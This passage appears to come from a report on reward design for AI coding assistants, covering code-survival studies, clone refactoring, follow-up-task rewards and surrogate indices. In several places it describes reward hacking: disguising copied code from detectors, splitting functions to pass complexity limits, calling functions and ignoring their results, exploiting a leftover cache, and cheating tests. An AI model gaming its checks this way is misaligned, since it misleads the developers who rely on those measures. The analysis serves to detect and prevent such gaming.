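A model could learn a lot from which code is retained if developers soon rewrote most AI-written code, and GitClear's early reports of rising churn suggested that they might. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested this in *Will It Survive?* by following 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects, each for at least five months. They compared agents' code with people's code in the same projects.

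Agents' code lasted at least as long as people's. By the end of 2025, developers or agents had changed or deleted 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of people's, when each pull request counted equally. The difference came mainly from Copilot and Codex. Devin's code did not clearly differ from people's over the whole period.

A reward based on two weeks of retention would give most merged code the maximum reward. After the first two weeks, about 92% of the lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were unchanged, as were 88% of Devin's and 90% of people's. Agents' and people's lines changed at about the same rate during that period, and their rates differed only later. Code that a developer accepts in an editor may change more before anyone merges it, so retention is probably more informative at that earlier stage.

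A shorter study was less favourable to agents. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,560 commits from people and the same number from each of five agents. They checked whether every line a commit added was still unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. People's commits passed this test slightly more often than any agent's.

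Large commits are less likely to pass this test. If each line has an independent 1% chance of changing, a 60-line commit survives intact 55% of the time and a 376-line commit only 2% of the time. The median pull request was roughly 60 lines for people and 376 for Claude Code. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Codex's pull requests were no larger than people's. Popescu and colleagues generally used the first commit in each agent's pull request, so some later changes may have been improvements that reviewers asked for before the merge.

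The measured survival rate of code can vary greatly depending on whether it is counted by line or by pull request. Rahman and colleagues give the example of 100 pull requests, where one adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later and the other 99 each add ten lines that never change. In this example, 91% of the lines have changed, but only 1% of the pull requests have. A reward based on retained characters has the same weakness as counting by line, because one large edit can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones.

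In November 2026, the same researchers tested how much such choices mattered by running 88 versions of the analysis on their data (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*). For the agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, the choices changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, when the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that its code changed sooner than people's. When they accounted for how lines in the same project often change together, only 3 did, about as many as when they shuffled the labels at random.

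Kraishan's cruder count of later commits is consistent with the results for Copilot's lines, since files that Copilot changed had somewhat fewer later commits than files that people changed.

### Why the code changed

Two pieces of code can last equally long and still differ in quality, because people change code for many reasons. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and recorded the purpose of each later change. In the raw data, 75.8% of lines written by agents survived, compared with 65.6% of lines written by people. But the agents' lines were newer on average, and projects differed greatly. When they compared code within the same project and allowed for its age, they found no significant difference in how quickly agents' and people's lines changed.

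They did find a difference in why lines were changed. Agents' lines had corrective changes, mainly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate than people's (95% range 5% to 112%). A reward for survival would barely reflect this difference. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's, a gap of about one line in a hundred, while far more lines had changed for other reasons.

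The evidence for this quality gap is unsettled. In *Will It Survive?*, bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed people's, a difference that could be due to chance. When Rahman and colleagues later applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result depended on how they classified the commits. Keyword classifications matched human judgement poorly, whereas language models' classifications matched people's about as well as people's matched one another's.

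Some code also lasts because of where it is. Rahman and colleagues found that lines in test files changed later than other lines, and that the supervised agents put 35.6% of their lines in those files, while people put 24.1%. A model trained on retention could raise its score by writing more tests, whether or not the project needed them.

An agent could also raise its score by leaving its own earlier work alone. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the changes that ended the life of agent-written lines. If the same model wrote the discount rule twice in one session, merging the copies would delete code it was about to be rewarded for, so a reward that counted each edit separately would penalise the merge. No study has tested whether models learn to leave their earlier work alone for this reason, but Composer's clarifying questions show that a model can learn to avoid edits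 when the reward penalises them.

Whether cleaning up counts as a loss depends partly on how the company tracks code. *Will It Survive?* counted a block of lines as modified if somebody moved it. So if an assistant wrote a good discount calculation in the checkout and a developer later moved it into a shared function, the assistant's code would appear to have failed. A tracker that follows lines when they move would avoid this mistake, but it would still give the forgotten copy in the refund module full credit for surviving.

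## Which longer-run rewards could correct the signal?

A reward for accepted suggestions could take account of later trouble by subtracting its expected cost. With the chances of acceptance assumed earlier, COPY earns 0.35 on average under Cursor's simplified formula and EXTRACT earns 0.05. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the shop changes the discount rule, a 30% chance that whoever changes it misses the copy, and a cost *L* when that happens. Only an accepted copy can cause a missed fix, so the expected reward for COPY becomes:

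```
0.35 − 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.30 × L  =  0.35 − 0.09L
```

EXTRACT overtakes COPY when *L* exceeds about 3.3 times the gap between the rewards for an accepted and a rejected suggestion, which is 1 in Cursor's example. If an accepted suggestion is worth a minute of a developer's time, EXTRACT is better once a missed fix takes more than about 3.3 minutes to deal with. Few wrong refunds can be sorted out that quickly. The hard part is estimating the chances for a particular edit soon enough to train on them.

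### Charging for the wrong abstraction too

A shared function can also cause trouble later, if its two uses drift apart and somebody has to untangle them. Suppose that untangling costs three-quarters as much as a missed fix. Developers accept EXTRACT 30% of the time, so its expected reward falls by 0.30 × 0.75*L* times the chance of drift:

| Chance that the uses drift apart | Expected reward for EXTRACT | When EXTRACT overtakes COPY |
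|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | *L* above 3.3 |
| 5% | 0.05 − 0.011*L* | *L* above 3.8 |
| 20% | 0.05 − 0.045*L* | *L* above 6.7 |
| 50% | 0.05 − 0.1125*L* | Never |

A reward that penalised only missed fixes would push the model towards extraction in all four cases, including the last, where copying is better.

The 20% row is misleading. Once a developer accepts them, the copy and the shared function have the same expected later penalty, 0.15*L*. EXTRACT overtakes COPY only because developers accept it half as often, so it incurs that penalty less often. By that point, both options have a lower expected reward than showing nothing, so training would teach the model to suggest nothing.

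This calculation gives silence no penalty, but the developer still needs the rule and may paste it in by hand. Suppose developers do that 80% of the time when they have no suggestion they like. The project then ends up with a copy 92% of the time if the assistant suggests COPY, 80% if it suggests nothing and 56% if it suggests EXTRACT. A fair reward would penalise all three options for the copies that follow. If the two uses of the rule never diverge, EXTRACT then scores higher than silence at any *L*, and higher than COPY when *L* exceeds about 5.6.

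There are several ways to estimate these later costs, and the quicker ones are further removed from the harm:

| Reward | What it measures | When it pays out | What it costs | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural score | Duplication, reuse, complexity or a judge's opinion of the edit | Seconds to minutes | Little for a code checker, more for a model judge | Disguise the copy, split it up, or call a function and ignore the result |
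| Next-change reward | How well a fresh agent carries out a hidden follow-up request | Minutes to hours | At least one extra agent run per edit | Prepare for predictable requests |
| Delayed outcome | Missed fixes and copies that later change together | Months | Long tracking for few useful events | Make the copy hard to connect with the later trouble |

### Scoring structure at the time of the edit

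Cursor already rewards its agent for correct, succinct code that follows software engineering principles, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Further rewards cover coding style and communication. Cursor describes these scores only in outline, so it is unclear whether a second copy of the discount rule would lower any of them. A succinctness score probably favours the one-line call over the twelve-line copy, but it could also favour the copy over an extraction, which changes more lines.

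Composer 2's reward also includes a penalty for effort:

```
penalty(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))
```

Here *x* is a weighted total of the model's thinking, tool calls, tool output, messages and turns, and *k* and *q* control the shape of the penalty curve. The penalty rises quickly at first and then flattens, so an extra step adds more to it on an easy task than on a long one. This could discourage reuse, because searching the repository for `order_discount` adds a tool call and perhaps several hundred tokens of output, while writing out the rule takes only about 75 tokens. In the earlier example, finding the function raised the average reward from 0.35 to 0.45, so a search that added more than 0.10 to the penalty would lower the overall reward.

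Cursor had to watch for side effects during training. At one stage the model began to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and at another it used almost nothing but the terminal. Cursor adds new behaviour rewards when it sees such habits. It also separately evaluates the quality of code and comments against written criteria.

Complexity limits are easy to game. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model may learn "to split code into artificially small functions to game a complexity metric". The discount rule contains five conditions, so its complexity is 6 by the usual count. If the limit were 5, the model could split its copy into one function for the thresholds, one for the bonuses and one for the maximum. Each would pass, but the refund module would still have its own version of the rule.

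Code checkers provide an easily computed reward for general tidiness. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses the score out of 10 from Pylint, a Python checker, and calculates it only when the output is valid code. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) builds a reward from a library of quality measures, including maintainability. Neither approach detects the problem in the refund module if the checker is run only on the new file, because the twelve lines are tidy by themselves.

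Quality scores also need to be paired with a test of whether the code works. Kadam reports a finding from *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) that a model rewarded for quality alone learned to write empty programs or only comments. An empty program scores well because it has no duplicates or complex functions. The paper's method therefore rewards passing tests as well as a clean analysis.

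Even the combined reward mainly improves what it measures. Kadam trained two open models with a reward for code that passed its tests and triggered no warnings. Maintainability warnings fell by about 14 per thousand lines compared with a single answer from the untrained models. But on measures outside the reward, such as complexity and assessments by two model judges, the trained models mostly did no better than an untrained model that wrote four answers and kept the one with the fewest warnings. The tasks were short, so the experiment provides little evidence about reuse across a project.

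### Penalising copies and rewarding calls

A more direct reward would compare each new function with the existing ones and penalise close matches, as the redundancy score for pull requests does. But because of that score's flaws, a model trained on it would get a higher reward for pasting the rule into a long function than for choosing EXTRACT.

Rewarding reuse avoids some of these problems. The reuse rate that Ma and colleagues measured could serve as a reward, because an automatic process generates the tasks and calculates the rate. A company could therefore produce enough tasks for training.

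But the check only tests whether the code calls the function. A model could write `order_discount(order, customer)`, ignore the result and calculate the discount again in its own code. A stricter check could make the function return a wrong number and test whether refunds change.

Ma and colleagues also have an automatic test for rewritten functions, but it would miss the discount rule. The test counts a function as rewritten if the agent doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that the original calls, excluding Python built-ins. To avoid false alarms, the test considers only functions that make at least three such calls. The discount rule makes none, since `round` is built in.

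Another option is to reward a model for making the whole program shorter, which *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) proposes for models that merge code into shared libraries. Two copies of the discount rule take 24 lines, while one function and two calls take about 16. The reward would favour EXTRACT here, but it would equally favour merging two rules that happen to look alike and will soon need to differ. The paper acknowledges that shorter code may not be more reusable.

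In *Generating refactored code accurately using reinforcement learning* (2024), researchers trained a model to extract functions. The model earned 1 point if the tool RefactoringMiner detected an extraction and lost 1 if it didn't, with further rewards for valid syntax and for compiling. None of these rewards depended on whether the extraction was useful, so moving any three lines into a new function would earn the point even if no other code called it.

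### Can models find and merge copies?

Rewarding a model for extracting shared code teaches it most efficiently if it already succeeds sometimes, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour the model has tried. Results from 2026 suggest that models find it much easier to merge known copies than to decide what to merge.

*Can large language models identify and refactor code clones?*, published in April 2026, tested GPT-4o on both tasks:

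| Clone type | Correctly identified | Correctly merged |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 100% | 84.2% |
| Type 2 | 51.2% | 54.6% |
| Type 3 | 85.6% | 33.1% |

The study used the output of JDeodorant, a conventional refactoring tool, as the correct answer for identification, so some of GPT-4o's "errors" may be disagreements about where one clone type ends and another begins. In another 20 cases from one Java project, GPT-5 merged 15 correctly and GPT-4o merged 14, while JDeodorant and AntiCopyPaster, another conventional tool, merged all 20. These models are now old, and the cases covered only Types 1 and 2, which suit the conventional tools.

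A tool can also help with those types before the copy reaches the project. *AntiCopyPaster 3.0* (AlOmar, Ashkenas and colleagues) describes an editor plugin that detects copies as the developer works and offers to extract a shared function. Thirteen developers tried it and were generally satisfied. An assistant could run a similar check on its own output, and the result could be used in the reward. The check would still miss many copies with changed lines and anything rewritten from scratch.

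Merging copies can change what a program does even when they match closely. *Code Clone Refactoring in C# with Lambda Expressions* (2025) explains that the usual way to handle differences between copies is to turn them into parameters. If a parameter contains a call with side effects, such as recording a payment, the program may make that call earlier than before. A reward for merging therefore needs tests that cover both places where the copies were.

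Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTaste*, examined the harder question of what to refactor. They collected 100 large refactorings by human developers and wrote rules describing the patterns each one removed and introduced. An agent's score depended on following those rules and keeping the project's tests passing. With detailed instructions, the best agent scored 69.6%. When the instructions named only an area to improve, every agent scored below 8% if it worked directly, without drafting proposals first. Letting agents draft several proposals, then picking the one closest to the human refactoring, raised the best score to 20.6%.

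The low scores may not reflect poor judgement, because the vague instructions averaged 38 characters and a sensible refactoring that differed from the human one would score badly. But Thillen and colleagues also saw agents take shortcuts and make minimal changes unless told to plan. They suggest using agreement with human refactorings as a training signal. This would teach the model to extract code where developers had, but also to imitate their mistakes.

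Agents have particular trouble with problems that span several files. *SmellBench* (2026) adds structural problems to clean code and tests whether agents can remove them. The best combination, Qwen Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 50.34, and the main weakness was a focus on local problems. The method would suit training because the original code provides an answer. A company could replace calls to `order_discount` with copies of the rule and reward the agent for restoring the calls.

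### Asking a model to judge

A model judge could take the purpose of code into account. If it were given both the refund module and the checkout, it might detect that they must calculate the same discount, even if one uses a table of thresholds and the other a chain of conditions.

Language models already serve as judges in training. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the developers used another model to score the many code repairs they couldn't test automatically. The trained model's success rate on real repair tasks rose from 41.9% to 44.3% in one setup and from 49.8% to 50.8% in another. The judge scored repairs, not structure, but *Themis* (2026) tests reward models on readability and maintainability as well, partly with preferences inferred from GitHub commits.

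It is unclear how far such judges can be trusted. Kadam cites a study in which a model's readability scores had almost no correlation with people's (0.02). In his own experiment, a judge's scores correlated at 0.79 with his ratings, and a colleague who rated most of the same outputs broadly agreed with him. But a judge that agrees with people on ordinary code may stop agreeing with them once another model has been trained to get high scores from it. The same review reports that people rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed an automatic checker.

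### Paying for the next change

Instead of guessing from the code how hard it will be to change, a company could have another agent change it. After the first model finishes the refund module, a fresh agent with no memory of that session would receive the result and a new request, such as "Raise the maximum discount to 60". Hidden tests would check both the checkout and refunds. The first model's reward would depend on whether the fresh agent succeeds and how much effort it needs:

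```
later reward = (success on the model's code − success on reference code)
               − w × (extra effort compared with the reference code)
```

Subtracting the result on reference code corrects for the difficulty of the request. Suppose the fresh agent succeeds 95% of the time when both modules call `order_discount` and 70% of the time when the refund module has a copy. If the reference uses the shared function, the reward for COPY falls by 0.25 before any penalty for effort.

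The request has to stay hidden while the first model works. Otherwise the model could prepare for that one change and neglect the rest.

Researchers have built the main parts of such a system as benchmarks. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces *SWE-Maintain*, which uses 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. The team turned each original commit into a short request with hidden tests, using the developers' own tests where possible. They replayed the developers' changes in sequence to check that no later change broke an earlier test, except where the developers had meant to alter that behaviour. An agent attempts each later request twice, once on the developers' code and once on code that it changed itself.

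Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, use a different method that works with existing benchmarks. They delete the bodies of the functions involved in a known bug or feature request and ask an agent to rewrite them. If the new version passes the existing tests, a second agent session receives the original request and builds on either the agent's functions or the human originals.

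### What the next agent finds difficult

The two teams reached different conclusions. Patel and colleagues tested four models on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, agents solved fewer requests when they started from agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. In one of the other four, agents solved 6.2 points more, but that result came from only 16 tasks.

Pan and colleagues compared 1,996 pairs of attempts and found an average drop of 5.6 points when agents built on their own changes. Most of the drop came from code that was already broken. In about two-thirds of cases, the inherited code failed tests from an earlier request. When the inherited code passed all of those tests and the next task wasn't already done, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a 95% range from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. When agents succeeded from both starting points,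 they used about the same number of tokens.

If that result holds generally, a next-change reward would mostly repeat what ordinary tests can measure with less effort. But *SWE-Maintain* is a weak test of duplication. The median project has only 1,744 lines of Python, so an agent can probably find a second copy easily. The median human change affects one file, and the selection excludes changes that only refactor code. Pan and colleagues measured complexity, size and several other properties of the agents' changes, but not whether those changes repeated existing code.

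One of their cases resembles the discount rule. An agent had to make a Python library work with a newer version of the language. The human developer had defined the necessary replacements once for the whole module, whereas the agent changed only the places that the task exercised. The agent later completed a follow-up request when it started from the developer's version, but failed when it started from its own. In another case, though, an agent failed because it reused its own faulty logic from the previous task, which a reward for reuse alone would have reinforced.

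Structural scores don't predict these failures well. Patel and colleagues looked at 405 cases in which an agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other. Differences in the complexity and length of the first agent's code didn't predict which starting point led to success. Changes in how that code checked its input or handled errors did, and were associated with 1.83 times the odds of failing only when starting from the agent's code. They didn't test duplication either, but the result is a reason for companies that can afford it to measure the next change directly.

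### Choosing the hidden requests

What a model learns from a next-change reward depends on which requests are chosen. To target harmful copies, a company could look for commits in which developers made the same change to two similar passages, or fixed one passage and corrected the other only later. In the Apache Mina crash described earlier, for example, the second fix came a release later. A hidden test for each passage would show whether the fresh agent found both.

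If every request came from such commits, the model would learn to share all similar code. The collection also needs cases in which developers deliberately changed only one of two similar passages. For the shop, one request might be to raise the maximum discount everywhere, and another to stop including the first-purchase bonus in refunds. A shared function makes the first change easier but may complicate the second. Using both kinds of request in realistic proportions would reward abstraction only where it tends to make later changes easier.

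One drawback of public histories is that models may remember them. Cursor notes that OpenAI stopped reporting results on one popular benchmark after finding that leading models could reproduce the official solutions from memory. A model that remembers a project's next commit could prepare for it. This seems rare in *SWE-Maintain*, where agents had already completed the next task in only 1.5% of the cases that passed earlier tests. However, those agents weren't rewarded for doing so.

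A reward for rebuilding deleted functions could also be gamed. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which an agent has to restore a deleted feature. In one, the model found a leftover type-checker cache and used it to work out a deleted function's signature. Companies would have to remove such traces before using rebuilt functions as a test of maintainability.

The model could also write for the next agent. Some of what it adds would be useful to people as well, such as a comment in the refund module about the same rule in the checkout. People would not benefit from an instruction telling the next agent how to pass its tests, or from a dozen unused options added in case a request needs them.

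Follow-up tasks also make training more expensive. If each takes about as much effort as the first task, trying two triples the cost of each training example, and the reference runs add more unless the company reuses their results. Finding enough projects is less of an obstacle, since *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes an automatic process that produced 10,159 environments for building whole programs. But it also notes that long tasks are expensive and delay feedback. A company could reserve follow-ups for edits that a quick check flags as possible duplication, plus a random sample of the rest to catch some of the disguised copies the check misses.

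However, a fresh agent may search the whole project for the number 40 every time and so find copies that a person would miss. Neither team tested people on the follow-up tasks, so a reward based on agents alone could underestimate the harm of copying in projects that people maintain.

### Waiting for the real outcome

Missed fixes are the harm itself, so a reward based on them would be the most relevant. A company could follow each accepted edit for a year and record whether somebody changed one copy of a rule and had to correct another later. It could also record copies that change together, which suggests that they express the same rule. In those cases the team remembered to update both copies, but the duplication still created extra work.

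The record would be incomplete, because a wrong refund that nobody notices would look the same in it as a harmless copy. A model that wrote its copies in unfamiliar forms would also score better, because it would be harder to connect a later fix with the original.

These outcomes are also too rare to learn from quickly. In the worked example, only 9% of suggested copies lead to a missed fix. With *L* at 5, subtracting those few large losses from the reward makes its variance about eight times that of acceptance alone. The company would need about eight times as many suggestions to estimate the average reward with the same precision, and would have to wait months for each result.

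### Predicting a slow outcome from quick measures

Economists and technology companies face a similar delay when they want to know whether a change will pay off in a year. Athey and colleagues proposed a surrogate index, which combines several quick measures into a prediction of the slow outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) writes it as:

```
index(S, X) = E[ Y | S, X ]
```

*Y* is the long-run outcome, *S* is the set of quick measures, *X* is what the company knew beforehand, and E means the average. For the shop, *Y* could be the hours lost to missed fixes within a year. *S* might include a clone detector's result, reviewers' comments and whether a fresh agent succeeds at a follow-up task, while *X* would include the project's size and programming language. The company would fit the prediction to old edits whose outcomes it knows, then apply it to new edits within hours.

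The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that a new model affects the long-run outcome *Y* only through the quick measures *S*, once the project's characteristics *X* are known. If two edits in similar projects have the same quick measures, the long-run outcome must not depend on which model wrote them. The method also assumes that the old relationship between quick measures and outcomes still holds for the new cases, and that the groups in the experiment are comparable, as random assignment would ensure.

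The index can work well when these assumptions hold. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used it to choose customer offers that would raise revenue over 18 months. From the second month onwards, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on the actual 18-month figures. By contrast, choosing offers directly by their effect on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

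*Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that people in industry also use the term more loosely, for a single short-run result, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, that stands in for the same measure's long-run value. For example, a company might use an edit's survival after an hour to forecast its survival after a year. That forecast could be accurate without measuring missed fixes.

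Hidden differences between projects can bias a better index as well. Careful teams probably have fewer copies and also miss fewer fixes for other reasons, so an index fitted to past projects could overstate how much a low clone count reduces missed fixes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such hidden causes can lead to a "surrogate paradox", in which a change improves the short-run measure but makes the long-run outcome worse.

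### What happens when a model trains on the index

Even an accurate index can fail once it becomes a reward. Suppose that 40% of a model's edits used to trigger the clone detector, and that 15% of those led to a missed fix, compared with 1% of the others. The expected rate is:

```
0.40 × 15%  +  0.60 × 1%  =  6.6%
```

Training on the index now teaches the model to reword its copies of the rule, so only 5% of edits trigger the detector and the index predicts a rate of 1.7%. If the model still writes as many copies as before, the true rate stays at 6.6%, or rises because people find the disguised copies harder to spot.

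After training, a low clone score may mean that a copy is well hidden, whereas before it usually meant that the edit contained no copy. In that case, the model affects the outcome without changing the quick measures, which breaks surrogacy, and the old data no longer apply to the new edits. Adding more measures to *S* catches some of these effects, but training then pushes the model towards those that *S* still misses.

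The company can limit the damage by refitting the index on outcomes from recent models and by stopping training before the score moves far outside the range of the old data. Both remedies are slow, because a yearly outcome can correct the index only after the edits are a year old.

### Learning from hindsight

Another way to shorten the wait is to simulate the outcome. Liang and colleagues show evaluators the simulated consequences of an assistant's advice before asking them to rate it. In a theoretical analysis, they find that training on these ratings generally serves users better than training on ratings given immediately.

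With code, a company can simulate the consequences of a choice instead of imagining them. It could raise the maximum discount in the checkout, process a refund and show the developer that the shop has paid back 20 too much. The developer would then choose between the copy and the shared function with that result on the screen. As with hidden requests, the company would need to select the simulations carefully, because a developer who sees only those in which the copies should have matched will come to favour sharing too much.

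A company could also use later discoveries to give its model more precise feedback than a single number. When Composer 2.5 makes a local mistake in a long session, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, checks how the hint changes the model's probabilities, and then trains the model to behave more like that without the hint. Cursor has applied this to coding style, among other things. If somebody traced a wrong refund to a copied rule, the company could set the same task for its current model and insert a hint such as "The checkout already calculates this discount". That would correct the decision to copy without penalising everything else in the session.

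### Combining the rewards

No measure is good enough to train on alone, but their weaknesses differ. A reasonable design would first require the code to pass its tests, then combine acceptance with a modest structural score. It would run follow-up requests on a sample of edits and use real missed fixes to adjust the weights every few months. The tests also need protection against cheating, since Kadam cites a benchmark on which GPT-5 cheated its tests in 76% of tasks.

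The discount rule gives a quick trial of the design on paper:

| What the model does | Reward it could fool | What should expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the rule as a table of thresholds | Text-based clone penalty | A request to raise the maximum everywhere |
| Calls `order_discount` and ignores the result | Credit for reuse | Replacing the function's result with a wrong number |
| Splits its copy into small functions | Complexity limit | A follow-up that needs edits in several of them |
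| Adds options for every request it can imagine | Follow-ups from public projects | Requests from private projects and human review |
| Merges two rules that should stay separate | Clone penalty and shorter code | A request that changes only one of them |
| Stays silent on hard tasks | Charges for later costs | The number of tasks that developers complete |

To find out whether the design works in practice, a company would need some measures that never enter the reward, such as a different type of clone detector, reviewers who don't know which model wrote the code, and follow-up requests from projects the model has never seen. Kadam recommends separating training and evaluation in this way, but only 70 of the 628 studies in his review measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve.

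The company should reserve at least one measure for occasional checks, keeping it out of both the reward and the choice of which model to release. Excluding it from the reward isn't enough if the company then releases whichever model scores best on it.

It could then train otherwise identical models on acceptance alone, acceptance plus the structural score, and the full combination, and randomly assign them to different teams. Suppose the full combination halved the clone count used in training. If the independent detector and the hidden requests showed a similar improvement, the model would probably be reusing more code. If they showed no improvement, it would probably have learned to write copies that the training count misses. If requests that should change only one module became harder, the reward would have favoured sharing too strongly. The teams' missed fixes over the following year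 would be the slowest check and the hardest to game.
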